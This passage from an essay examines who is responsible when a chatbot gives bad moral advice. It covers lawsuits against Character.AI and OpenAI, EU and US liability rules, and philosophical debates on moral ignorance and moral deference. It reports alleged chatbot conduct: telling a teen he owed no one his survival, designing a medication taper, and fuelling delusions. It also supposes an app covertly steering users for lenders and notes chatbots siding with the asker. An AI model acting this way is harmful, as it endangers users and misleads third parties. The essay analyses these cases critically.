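Free speech protections are a further obstacle to liability in the United States. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes Character.AI's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech. The *Garcia* judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. She asked whether the output expresses anything, a question similar to the philosophers' dispute about whether chatbots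 can make assertions. A company defending moral advice might do better than Character.AI did, because the First Amendment would clearly protect an opinion about what we owe our families if a person had written it.

### What courts have decided

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A man booked flights after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded the man about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

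The Moffatt ruling does not bind other courts, though the German decision against a medical practice supports the same conclusion. The Moffatt ruling would help the wife only against the companies' excuse that the chatbot was speaking for itself. Moffatt relied on the statement and lost the money himself, and anyone could check the statement against the airline's policy. Misrepresentation generally requires a false statement of fact, and a verdict about loyalty isn't one. Dana's chatbot would have come much closer to misrepresentation if it had told her that a co-signer owes nothing when the borrower fails to pay.

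*Garcia* ended without a trial. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders back and licensed the company's model, agreed "in principle" to settle (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). ABC17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The settlement left the judge's early ruling in place, but no jury decided whether the app caused the death and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning about products. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman warned that interim wins like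 this ruling could give claimants false hope.

*Raine v. OpenAI* comes closer to moral advice, because ChatGPT allegedly told a user what he owed his family. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, on claims including negligence and defective design. According to their complaint, when he worried about how his death would affect them, ChatGPT replied that he did not owe anyone his survival. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. In early December 2026, KQED reported that the families suing in San Francisco did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

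Several later suits also concern advice or encouragement, and their claims are likewise only allegations.

- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They argue that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports.
- A man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
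- Eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations echo earlier ones against Meta, the owner of Facebook.

In the private suits described here, the alleged harm is death or serious injury to the user. None is about whether a company must pay a third party who lost money because a user followed its chatbot's moral advice.

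### If the company goes bankrupt

A user with a good claim will recover little from a company that cannot pay. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

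A Chapter 11 bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company. People with claims must normally register them by a deadline, then share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. The company is also asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer can run the same app without taking on the old claims, and claimants must seek payment from the proceeds of the sale.

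There may not be much money for creditors. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bids as over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and certain other assets. Only $24.7 million of the first bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids would bring in at most about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before legal fees. A hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sales go through, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). If Character.AI still owes any of the settlement money from January, the families it settled with are creditors too.

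Claimants can sometimes turn to the company's insurers or to another defendant. The pause on lawsuits during bankruptcy does not usually protect other companies. The *Garcia* judge allowed a claim that Google aided the wrongdoing, based on allegations that Google knew of the dangers and supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs. If the counselling app's owner went bankrupt, the wife would want a claim against the developer.

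### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the old rules, although a substantially updated product may count as new.

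The directive covers stand-alone software, software provided as a service, and AI systems, according to Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024). DataGuidance, a legal information service, adds that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand also counts as one, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), so both companies in Dana's case could be liable.

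But according to the directive's introduction, information is not a product, and it is unclear how far this excludes a chatbot's answers. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the physical newspaper. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot uses software to produce each answer, so a claimant could argue that the software itself is defective.

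The directive provides compensation only for the kinds of damage it lists. According to a European Parliament summary, these include death, personal injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health" and damage to property. The directive's introduction states that purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself.

| Harm | American negligence law | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
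| A user dies after following the advice | Covered | Covered |
| The wife develops diagnosed depression after her loss | Covered only in limited circumstances | Covered in principle |
| The wife loses her savings | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| Dana comes to hold a worse moral view | Not covered | Not covered |

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation under national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over them.

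The withdrawn proposal would not have helped the wife much. Its introduction excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, on the ground that the damage is traceable to that person. Dana's case fits this exclusion almost exactly, and a new proposal could exclude such cases too.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others. Another provision covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. The harm can be financial and can fall on a third party, so the ban extends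 to losses like the wife's, which the product rules leave out. But bad advice given honestly isn't a manipulative technique. The ban would more plausibly cover an app that secretly steered users towards silence because lenders paid its owner. Fines for breaking the ban can be large, but they go to the authorities rather than to the wife.

### State laws in the US

California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if users might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York imposes similar duties, but only its attorney general can enforce them. Neither state's law sets a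 standard for the quality of a chatbot's moral advice.

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah had passed a narrower rule in 2024, under which a company that breaks certain consumer laws cannot excuse itself by saying that generative AI made the statement.

Assembly Bill 316 still lets a company use much of Matthias's argument. The company can present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In Dana's case, the developer could not argue that "the model did it", but it could argue that nobody could have predicted this answer and that Dana chose to follow it.

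### Disclaimers and terms of use

Chatbots often come with a notice that their answers may be wrong, and with terms of use that limit what the company will pay. Such a notice can defeat some claims. According to the *Garcia* order, a Florida claimant who did not read a product's warning, or who already knew of the danger, cannot blame the harm on a failure to warn. But a court might find a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" too vague, because it doesn't warn users that the chatbot tends to overlook other people's money.

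Terms of use are a contract between the company and the user. They can limit refunds, send disputes to private arbitration, and specify who bears certain losses. ActuIA reports, for example, that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. Dana may have accepted such terms when she opened the app. The wife did not, so the terms cannot waive her rights.

A disclaimer could still weaken her claim indirectly. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after a bank wrongly vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a careless adviser can be liable for purely financial loss if it has taken responsibility for the advice. But the agency lost its case because the bank had answered "without responsibility". If the wife had to show that the app's owner had taken responsibility for its advice, a similar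 line in the terms would count against her.

The law also limits what liability a company can exclude through its terms. In Britain, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. California does not enforce terms that excuse a company's own fraud or wilful injury. The revised EU directive forbids contracts that exclude the liability it creates. Children can often cancel their agreements, and Garcia disowned any contract between her son and Character.AI.

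A company may also still be liable for a wrong statement if it gives the correct information elsewhere. Air Canada's chatbot had linked to a page with the right policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. An app sold as a source of family advice has a similar problem if its terms tell users not to rely on that advice.

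## The responsibility of the user who follows the advice

Terms of use can limit what Dana may claim from the companies, but they do not determine what she owes the wife. If the wife asks Dana why she kept quiet, Dana's natural answer is, "I asked the chatbot, and it told me that was the right thing to do." How good an excuse this is depends on what the chatbot got wrong.

### Mistakes about facts

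Suppose the chatbot had told Dana that a co-signer owes nothing if the borrower fails to pay, and she had believed it. She would then have thought that the signature she was keeping quiet about was harmless. Most philosophers accept that a mistake like this can excuse someone. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, believing it is sugar. Anne has poisoned Bill, but she is not to blame if she had no reason to suspect that it wasn't sugar.

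The excuse fails if the user was careless about what she believed. Gideon Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines a walker called Ed who strays onto private land. Ed has an excuse if he watched for signs and missed them. He didn't need to check the property records at the municipal office, because an ordinarily prudent walker wouldn't. He has an excuse even if his backpack happens to contain a map of the property lines, because he had no reason to look for it.

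Dana would have had some reason to doubt the claim about co-signers, since a lender has no use for a co-signer who owes nothing. But many prudent people know little about loans and might have believed it. A professional has to be more careful. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) mentions an attorney who relied on AI tools and submitted documents containing false information in October 2024. A judge recommended a $15,000 fine. The attorney could hardly blame the software, because checking such documents was his job.

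In the original case, however, Dana knew the facts about the gambling and the loan. The chatbot misled her only about what she ought to do, and philosophers disagree about whether that excuses her.

### Rosen's argument that moral ignorance excuses

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, argues that moral ignorance can excuse in the same way as ignorance of facts. Put together with his other writings on the subject, the argument runs:

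1. Someone who does wrong without knowing that it is wrong is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. She is to blame for not knowing only if she failed to take reasonable steps to find out, and is to blame for that failure.
3. Both of these principles apply to ignorance of right and wrong as well as to ignorance of facts.
4. So someone who takes reasonable steps and still ends up with a false moral view is not to blame for acting on it.

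Anne and Ed support the first premise. The second rests on the idea that we can't choose our beliefs at will, only what we do in forming them, such as asking a question or stopping to think.

For the third premise, Rosen describes a Sumerian lord who trades in slaves at a time when nobody objects to slavery. The lord acts wrongly, but Rosen thinks only a moral genius could have seen it. Another example is an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not for his daughters', as everyone he takes seriously would do. Rosen thinks neither man is to blame. When the father understands what he did, he should apologise to his daughters and make amends if he can, but nobody could reasonably have expected him to know better at the time.

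More radically, the argument implies that people are to blame only for wrongs that trace back to something they did knowing it was wrong. Suppose someone failed to take a reasonable step because she didn't realise she ought to take it. By the first premise, she is to blame for that failure only if she is to blame for not realising, and that requires an earlier failure for which she is to blame. If she didn't realise the earlier failure was wrong either, the same reasoning applies to it, until we reach something she knew was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), most philosophers think the argument must be mistaken somewhere, because it leaves so few wrongdoers to blame.

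If we don't follow the chain back that far, Rosen's argument does little to excuse Dana. She asked one chatbot once about a loan that could ruin her brother's wife. She could have asked her aunt, or considered what she would want to know before signing. Rosen concedes that the lord would have had less excuse if the objections to slavery had been obvious, and the case for warning the wife was obvious enough to Dana. If we do follow the chain back, Dana has an excuse as long as she honestly thought that asking a chatbot was careful enough. This seems too generous, since her excuse would improve the less care she thought a decision needed.

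The user may not have been ignorant in a way that would excuse her. Alexander Guerrero has argued that people can be to blame for acting while unsure. Harman illustrates the point with Alice, who thinks there is a 50% chance that a powder is cyanide and spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. Alice doesn't know that the powder is poison, but this doesn't excuse her.

Dana asked because she was unsure, and "loyalty comes first" is a weak reason to become sure. If the answer left her 70% confident that silence was all right, she knowingly took a 30% chance of wronging the wife. Speaking up might also have been wrong, because it meant breaking her brother's confidence, and Harman allows that someone may be blameless if she has no option she is sure is permissible. But silence risked more harm. Speaking up would probably have caused a family row, whereas silence could cost the wife her savings, and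 Dana could not undo that once the wife had signed.

### Harman's reply

Harman rejects the third premise. Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, but the slaveholder knows that he is enslaving people. Harman holds that people are to blame for wrongdoing that results from caring too little about what matters morally, such as other people's suffering, even if they want to be good.

Her clearest example comes from *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (Harman 2019). Carl belongs to a Mafia family and believes that only loyalty matters morally. When a shopkeeper refuses to pay for protection, Carl kills him, thinking it his duty. Carl has thought about morality a reasonable amount and knows that other people disagree with him, so he seems blameless by Rosen's principle, but Harman thinks he is obviously to blame.

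Rosen could deny this, and Harman admits in her earlier paper that she has no independent argument for her view beyond the blame such people seem to deserve. But denying it has a serious drawback, because if Carl's sincerity excuses him, it is hard to see which fanatics Rosen could still blame.

Dana acted on much the same principle as Carl, but she was worried enough about the wife to ask for advice. On Harman's account, the question is whether her silence shows that she cared too little, which depends partly on what the advice changed. If Dana was about to phone the wife and the chatbot talked her out of it, her silence may show mainly that she trusted a bad adviser. If she was hoping to keep quiet and the chatbot told her she could, her silence shows how little she cared about the wife's savings, and the advice does little to excuse her.

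Harman would probably not excuse Dana even if the chatbot had convinced her. Harman accepts that we can learn moral truths from what others tell us. In her example, a university teacher named Kevin emails an experienced colleague about a struggling student. The colleague replies that it would be wrong to fail the student, and Kevin comes to know this from the reply. This creates a problem for Harman, because if Kevin can gain knowledge this way, a trusted colleague's mistake could presumably give him an equally reasonable false belief, and it seems unfair to blame him for acting on a reasonable belief.

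She answers that ordinary life gives people so much evidence for true moral claims that nobody's word can make it reasonable to believe false ones. Dana, for example, probably knows how it feels to find out too late what the rest of her family already knew. That experience gave her evidence, even if she didn't see what followed from it.

Harman calls this proposal speculative, and it is hard to believe that it holds for every moral question, since people with long experience of life still disagree on some questions after years of thought. The proposal is more plausible for the question of whether to let a relative sign away her savings.

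She also makes an exception for cases where false information about the facts makes it reasonable to hold a false moral view. If the chatbot had assured Dana that the wife must already know about the gambling, Dana might have had an excuse like Anne's. Moral advice often mixes factual claims with moral ones, so a fair judge would ask which kind the user relied on.

Harman's view fits Dana's original case better than Rosen's does, because Dana knew exactly what she was keeping from the wife. But some variations of the case show that the care she took still affects how much blame she deserves.

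### If Dana were fifteen, or kept asking, or had reason to trust the chatbot

If Dana is fifteen, she is less to blame on nearly every theory. Harman limits her claim about evidence to "mature agents", and Rosen asks only what morality requires of people like Dana in her circumstances. Mason (2015) separates ordinary blame, for doing what one knows to be wrong, from "objective" blame, for ill will in someone who doesn't know better. She thinks unfortunate formative circumstances can undermine the objective kind. A fifteen-year-old has probably never seen a loan agreement, and Dana's adult brother should not have asked her to keep such a secret. The wife can still ask Dana what happened, but she should direct her anger at the adults.

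Suppose instead that Dana is an adult who asked five times and stopped when the chatbot told her to keep the secret. Even a chatbot that rarely recommends silence will do so if asked enough times. If it does so in one answer out of ten, Dana has a 41% chance of getting that answer at least once in five attempts, and if it does so in one out of five, her chance is 67%. Four of the five answers she received favoured warning the wife, so the answers as a whole support telling the wife.

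Michele Moody-Adams describes motivated ignorance, which is failing to see that an act is wrong because one doesn't want to see it. William FitzPatrick argues that people are to blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance or laziness, even if they never notice the vice. Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to correct a fault they don't recognise. His objection is weaker in Dana's case, because she had read four answers telling her what she didn't want to hear. If she realised by the third attempt that she was looking for permission, she is to blame even on the most radical version of Rosen's argument.

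Asking five times is wrong only if Dana ignores the answers she dislikes. Describing the situation again as the wife might see it would be sensible, since retelling a story from another point of view changes about a quarter of models' verdicts.

Finally, Dana might have had reason to think the chatbot was reliable, because it had given her a year of good advice about her family. On Rosen's view, this strengthens her excuse, since consulting a trusted adviser is a reasonable step. Harman's view implies that it makes little difference, because Dana still had all the evidence she needed.

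But how did Dana know that the earlier advice was good? If she judged it for herself, she could have judged this answer too. If she went by results, such as quarrels that blew over, she learned that the chatbot was good at calming her family down, which doesn't show that it is fair to people who aren't in the conversation. She has a better excuse if the app's owner told her that counsellors had tested it on cases like hers. That would make her trust more reasonable and give the owner more to answer for. (Whether it is a fault to take a moral verdict on trust even when it is right is a separate question.)

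### How people punish someone who followed advice

Leib and colleagues tested whether people accept advice as an excuse when punishing costs them money. They first had 51 people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write short texts recommending either a selfish or a generous choice. Then 60 other people chose either to keep 100 points and give a charity nothing, or to keep 60 and give it 40. Only some of them read a piece of advice first. A hundred points were worth £4, and the charity was a United Nations scheme for offsetting carbon emissions.

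In the main stage, 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans, decided how much to punish these people. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on a punishment, and every point spent took three points from the person who had made the choice. Evaluators made ten such decisions, one for every combination of choice and advice. The researchers then picked a tenth of the evaluators at random and carried out one decision from each.

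Evaluators spent an average of 5.27 points punishing a selfish choice and 1.96 punishing a generous one. The table gives the averages for selfish choices.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Human adviser | AI adviser | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.41 |
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 | 4.34 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 | 6.12 |

Following selfish advice was therefore a partial excuse. It reduced the average penalty by about a fifth, from about 65p to 52p. The penalty rose to about 73p for people who had ignored generous advice.

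Whether a human or an AI had written the advice made no detectable difference to the evaluators' judgments. Leib and colleagues had predicted, before collecting the data, that evaluators would be more lenient toward people who followed a human's selfish advice, because a human adviser could take more responsibility. The study was large enough to rule out a difference much larger than a third of a point.

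Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the person who chose) to 100 (all with the adviser). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.79 for a human adviser and 35.74 for an AI. Evaluators thus held people who followed the AI slightly more responsible. But the gap is only two points, and Leib and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory. The evaluators may have answered sincerely but not thought the difference worth paying to act on.

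The experiment is good evidence about small acts of selfishness, but Dana's situation differs in several ways. The evaluators never read the advice, so they couldn't tell a persuasive argument from a bare instruction. Unlike Dana, the people who received the advice hadn't sought it. Their choice concerned one small donation and didn't ruin any identifiable person. The evaluators also read that the AI worked by predicting the next word, much like predictive text on a phone. Companies rarely describe their chatbots to customers in those terms, and people might be more forgiving towards someone who had followed what seemed to be an expert.

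### Blaming the human partner

Other work suggests that people may blame a human more when their teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, they held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human.

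This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human. In the last study, they rated their own responsibility at 55.64 with an AI teammate and 45.30 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as having little autonomy, since it works within limits that others have set. Participants' views about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the result.

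The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which makes false patterns easier to find, but the effect appeared in all four studies. Results about teammates also may not apply to advisers. In the bank story, nobody knew who had made the mistake, whereas in Leib and colleagues' experiment everyone knew who had made the choice, which may be why the gap there was so much smaller. If perceived autonomy is the explanation, a company could lead people to blame users more by calling its chatbot a tool, without changing its answers.

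Leib and colleagues report that earlier findings are mixed. In some studies people held humans and machines similarly responsible for the same wrong, and in others they blamed the humans more. Most of those studies involved imaginary cases and machines that acted rather than gave advice.

### Moral outsourcing

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, coined the term "moral outsourcing" for shifting responsibility for ethical decisions to something outside oneself, often an algorithm. She was thinking largely of technologists who blame the technology for harm they helped cause. Users can do it too. Dana would be outsourcing her decision if she asked the chatbot so that she could point to its answer whatever happened.

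People may ask for advice because they need help with a decision or because they want someone else to take responsibility for it, and it can be hard for an observer to tell which. There is little evidence that people consult AI systems to shed responsibility, and some evidence against it. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for their decisions preferred human advisers to algorithms, perhaps because they thought an algorithm would be harder to blame. In earlier work by Leib and others, people felt that they shared responsibility with an adviser to the same degree whether it was a human or an AI, but this does not show that they sought advice for that reason.

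The participants who imagined working at the bank took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, which is the opposite of outsourcing it. But the mistake was imaginary, so accepting blame for it had no consequences for them.

The evidence is better for people who delegate the whole task. In experiments by Köbis and others (2024), which Leib and colleagues describe, people who could profit by lying were more dishonest when they delegated the decision to an AI system than when they decided for themselves. They cheated more when they gave the system a general goal or chose its training data than when they had to write explicit rules. A vague instruction lets someone profit from a lie without explicitly telling the system to lie. Similarly, if Dana asks a chatbot how to be a supportive sister and never mentions the loan, she might get the answer she wants without asking for it.

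A better test of outsourcing would let people choose between a verdict and a list of considerations, after telling half of them that they will have to justify their decision to the person it affects. If that half asked for the verdict more often than the others did, and then cited it in their defence, that would be a sign that they wanted protection from blame, since the considerations would be at least as useful to someone who only wanted to decide well.

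### What people do and what Dana deserves

These experiments can't settle how much blame Dana deserves, because they measure how people assign blame, which may not be how they should. In Leib and colleagues' data, for example, evaluators spent about 2.2 points on punishing people who received selfish advice, rejected it and gave to the charity, compared with 1.92 points for people who gave without receiving any advice. Some evaluators seem to have punished people simply for disobeying, and it is hard to think of a moral theory on which someone deserves a penalty for ignoring bad advice.

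The discount of a fifth for following selfish advice could be a similar mistake, or it could be roughly right. Rosen would excuse the person entirely if he sincerely believed the advice after taking reasonable care. For Harman, blame would depend on whether he kept the money because he cared too little about the cause. The evaluators knew neither, so they were probably applying a rule of thumb that selfish advice makes a selfish choice somewhat less the chooser's own.

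How people assign blame still matters to Dana, since relatives decide whether to forgive her and jurors may decide whether a company has to pay. But the way researchers asked about blame could also mislead people who rely on the answers. Leib and colleagues had evaluators divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the adviser and the person who chose, although two people can each be fully to blame for the same wrong. When people followed an AI's selfish advice, the evaluators gave the AI more than a third of the responsibility, although it probably can't bear any. Some of them may have meant the company that made it, which the scale didn't include.

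## Accepting a moral view on trust

Suppose the chatbot had told Dana to warn the wife, and Dana had done so only because it told her to. The wife would still have her savings and nobody would have anything to complain about, but many philosophers think something would be missing.

In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) contrasts a friend who tells you it is raining with a friend who tells you a war is unjust. You can simply believe the first friend, but it seems you should think through the second friend's claim yourself, however trustworthy she is.

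Moral deference means accepting a moral verdict because of who gave it, not because of the reasons for it. Philosophers who think something is wrong with this are called pessimists about moral testimony ("testimony" means what people tell us). Optimists think it is no worse than relying on others for anything else. Few pessimists think moral deference is always wrong, since children have to defer and adults may have to in an emergency. Most also don't deny that we can learn moral truths this way. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that all the major theories of how testimony justifies a belief also apply to moral beliefs.

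### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Someone who wants a steak but is troubled by the suffering of animals types in the question and learns what to do. Howell is happy to depend on his phone to find a restaurant, but depending on it for moral answers seems wrong to him, even if there are objective moral truths and everyone knows that the app reports them reliably. So the risk that the app is mistaken can't be the only reason it seems wrong.

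One of its users is Gary, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own intuitions. He has no patience for moral theory and fears that studying it would only make his mistakes more sophisticated. Whenever he faces a moral question, he asks the app and follows its answer. Gary is conscientious, and he may well behave better than most people.

Some ways of using the app seem more troubling than others. If Dana asks whether a co-signer has to pay when the borrower can't, she relies on the app for a fact and still makes the moral judgement herself. If she says she values both honesty and loyalty and asks which should take priority here, the app weighs values she already holds, as a family priest might. The most troubling case is when she asks whether her sister-in-law's interests matter at all and adopts whatever value the app supplies.

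Howell also describes a kind of moral amnesia. If a man who has lost his memory learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But if he learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that view just because he once held it. Fear of manipulation doesn't explain the oddness, because he has little reason to fear that his past self was trying to manipulate him.

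### What Gary might lack

One answer is moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong and being able to judge similar cases oneself. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) describes it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why Dana should warn the wife can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the verdict from the reasons and give the reasons for the verdict, both in this case and in similar ones. Suppose that a month later Dana's brother is about to sell a neighbour a car with bad brakes and asks her to keep quiet. Unless she understood why she should warn the wife, she will have to ask again what to do.

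Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit people deserve. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

However, the verdict didn't take any understanding away from Dana. If she couldn't see before asking why she should warn the wife, she is no worse off afterwards, and she can still think about why. In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz reports Hills's argument that someone who takes her pastor's word when she could have worked out the answer gains nothing useful, and may be less likely to find the right basis for her belief. That is plausible for people who stop thinking once they have an answer, but some people keep thinking.

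People also rely on their own moral intuitions without being able to explain them, as Fileva points out, and hardly anyone objects. Howell imagines Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it but can't say much about why. She lacks much of what Hills calls understanding, yet she is admirable in a way that Gary may not be.

Howell's own explanation is that Gary's beliefs are cut off from the rest of his character. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to give and is glad when she has. Someone who learns from an app that giving is right may still resent giving. Howell compares this to hearing from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, which can convince you without making you want to listen to it. When Gary helps someone, he does so because he wants to do what is right, but perhaps not out of kindness.

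Hills replies that beliefs people form for themselves can be cut off in the same way, since someone might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. A belief taken on trust can also be a first step towards caring. Dana might warn the wife because the app told her to, see how relieved the wife is, and care more about people in that position from then on. Howell could accept this, since he claims only that relying on someone's word is less than ideal and agrees that people should often do it. But then his argument gives Gary no reason to delete the app, at least until Gary's judgement improves.

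Perhaps Gary has lost his autonomy, an explanation Fileva traces to the philosopher Julia Driver. Fileva's example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgement for years. The employer turned out to be misguided, and Stevens reflects that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. But Gary freely chooses whether and whom to ask, and he could ignore the answer. A car owner who leaves her brakes to a mechanic gives up just as much control, and nobody thinks she has lost her autonomy.

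Fileva herself thinks that people who defer on moral questions fail others. In her account, Western societies expect every adult to help work out what is right, somewhat as they expect citizens to take part in politics. By contrast, we leave physics to physicists because nobody thinks it would go better if everyone contributed. She accepts that some religious and traditional societies expect people to defer on moral questions too. Her explanation applies well to chatbots, because if millions of people took their moral views from one system, fewer people would be left to notice its mistakes.

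Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) considers a more radical possibility, that we don't really believe in moral facts. If there were moral facts as there are facts of geography, some people would presumably know more of them than others, and asking those people should seem normal, but it seems odd. Moral questions might instead be like the question of whether coriander tastes nice to you, which there would be little point in asking an expert. McGrath presents this as a serious puzzle for moral realists, not as a proof that they are wrong.

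Hills objects that if there were no moral truths or justified moral beliefs, the sensible reaction would be to stop making moral judgements, whereas people who feel uneasy about Google Morals think they should make up their own minds. Realists also have another explanation. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference seems suspicious because deferring to someone no better placed than you is suspicious in any subject. If so, moral deference should seem less odd when the adviser is clearly the better judge.

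### Ordinary advice

People take moral advice all the time, and usually nobody minds. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple planning their wedding. The bride's parents have offered what they can, and the couple consult a friend whose judgement they trust about whether it would be fair to ask the groom's richer parents for more. In another example, a girl's friends are playing pranks on a new classmate, and she asks someone else whether this is teasing or bullying.

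Sliwa gives two reasons for asking someone else. First, an outsider may see things more clearly, because the couple would save money if the answer were yes and the girl would like to think well of her friends. Second, some people are better at certain moral distinctions because they have had more practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings, for example, may be quicker to notice unfairness.

She thinks the cases that make deference look bad are bad for other reasons. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. We are disturbed that he needs to ask, but given that he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. In another, a woman accepts a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. The trouble is that thoughtful people disagree about this, and another friend might have told her the opposite. It would be just as unwise to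 trust one expert's word that a painting is a Monet when other experts say it is a fake.

Fileva suggests that this leaves Sliwa with a dilemma. If the question is easy, there is something wrong with the person who has to ask it, and if it is controversial, the answer isn't reliable. Sliwa can reply that many questions fall in between. The wedding question, for example, could puzzle decent people but isn't famously disputed.

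Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, argues that objections based on ordinary advice face problems once their proponents fill in the details. One such detail is what the friend says. If she tells the couple, "Ask them, because they would hate to see you in debt," the couple may be weighing the reason she gives rather than deferring to her.

Dana had a good reason to ask someone, because she loves her brother and might have favoured him. But an outsider can correct a bias only if they don't share it. The chatbot knew only Dana's version of events, and chatbots sometimes side with the person asking.

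### How deferring could reduce wrongdoing

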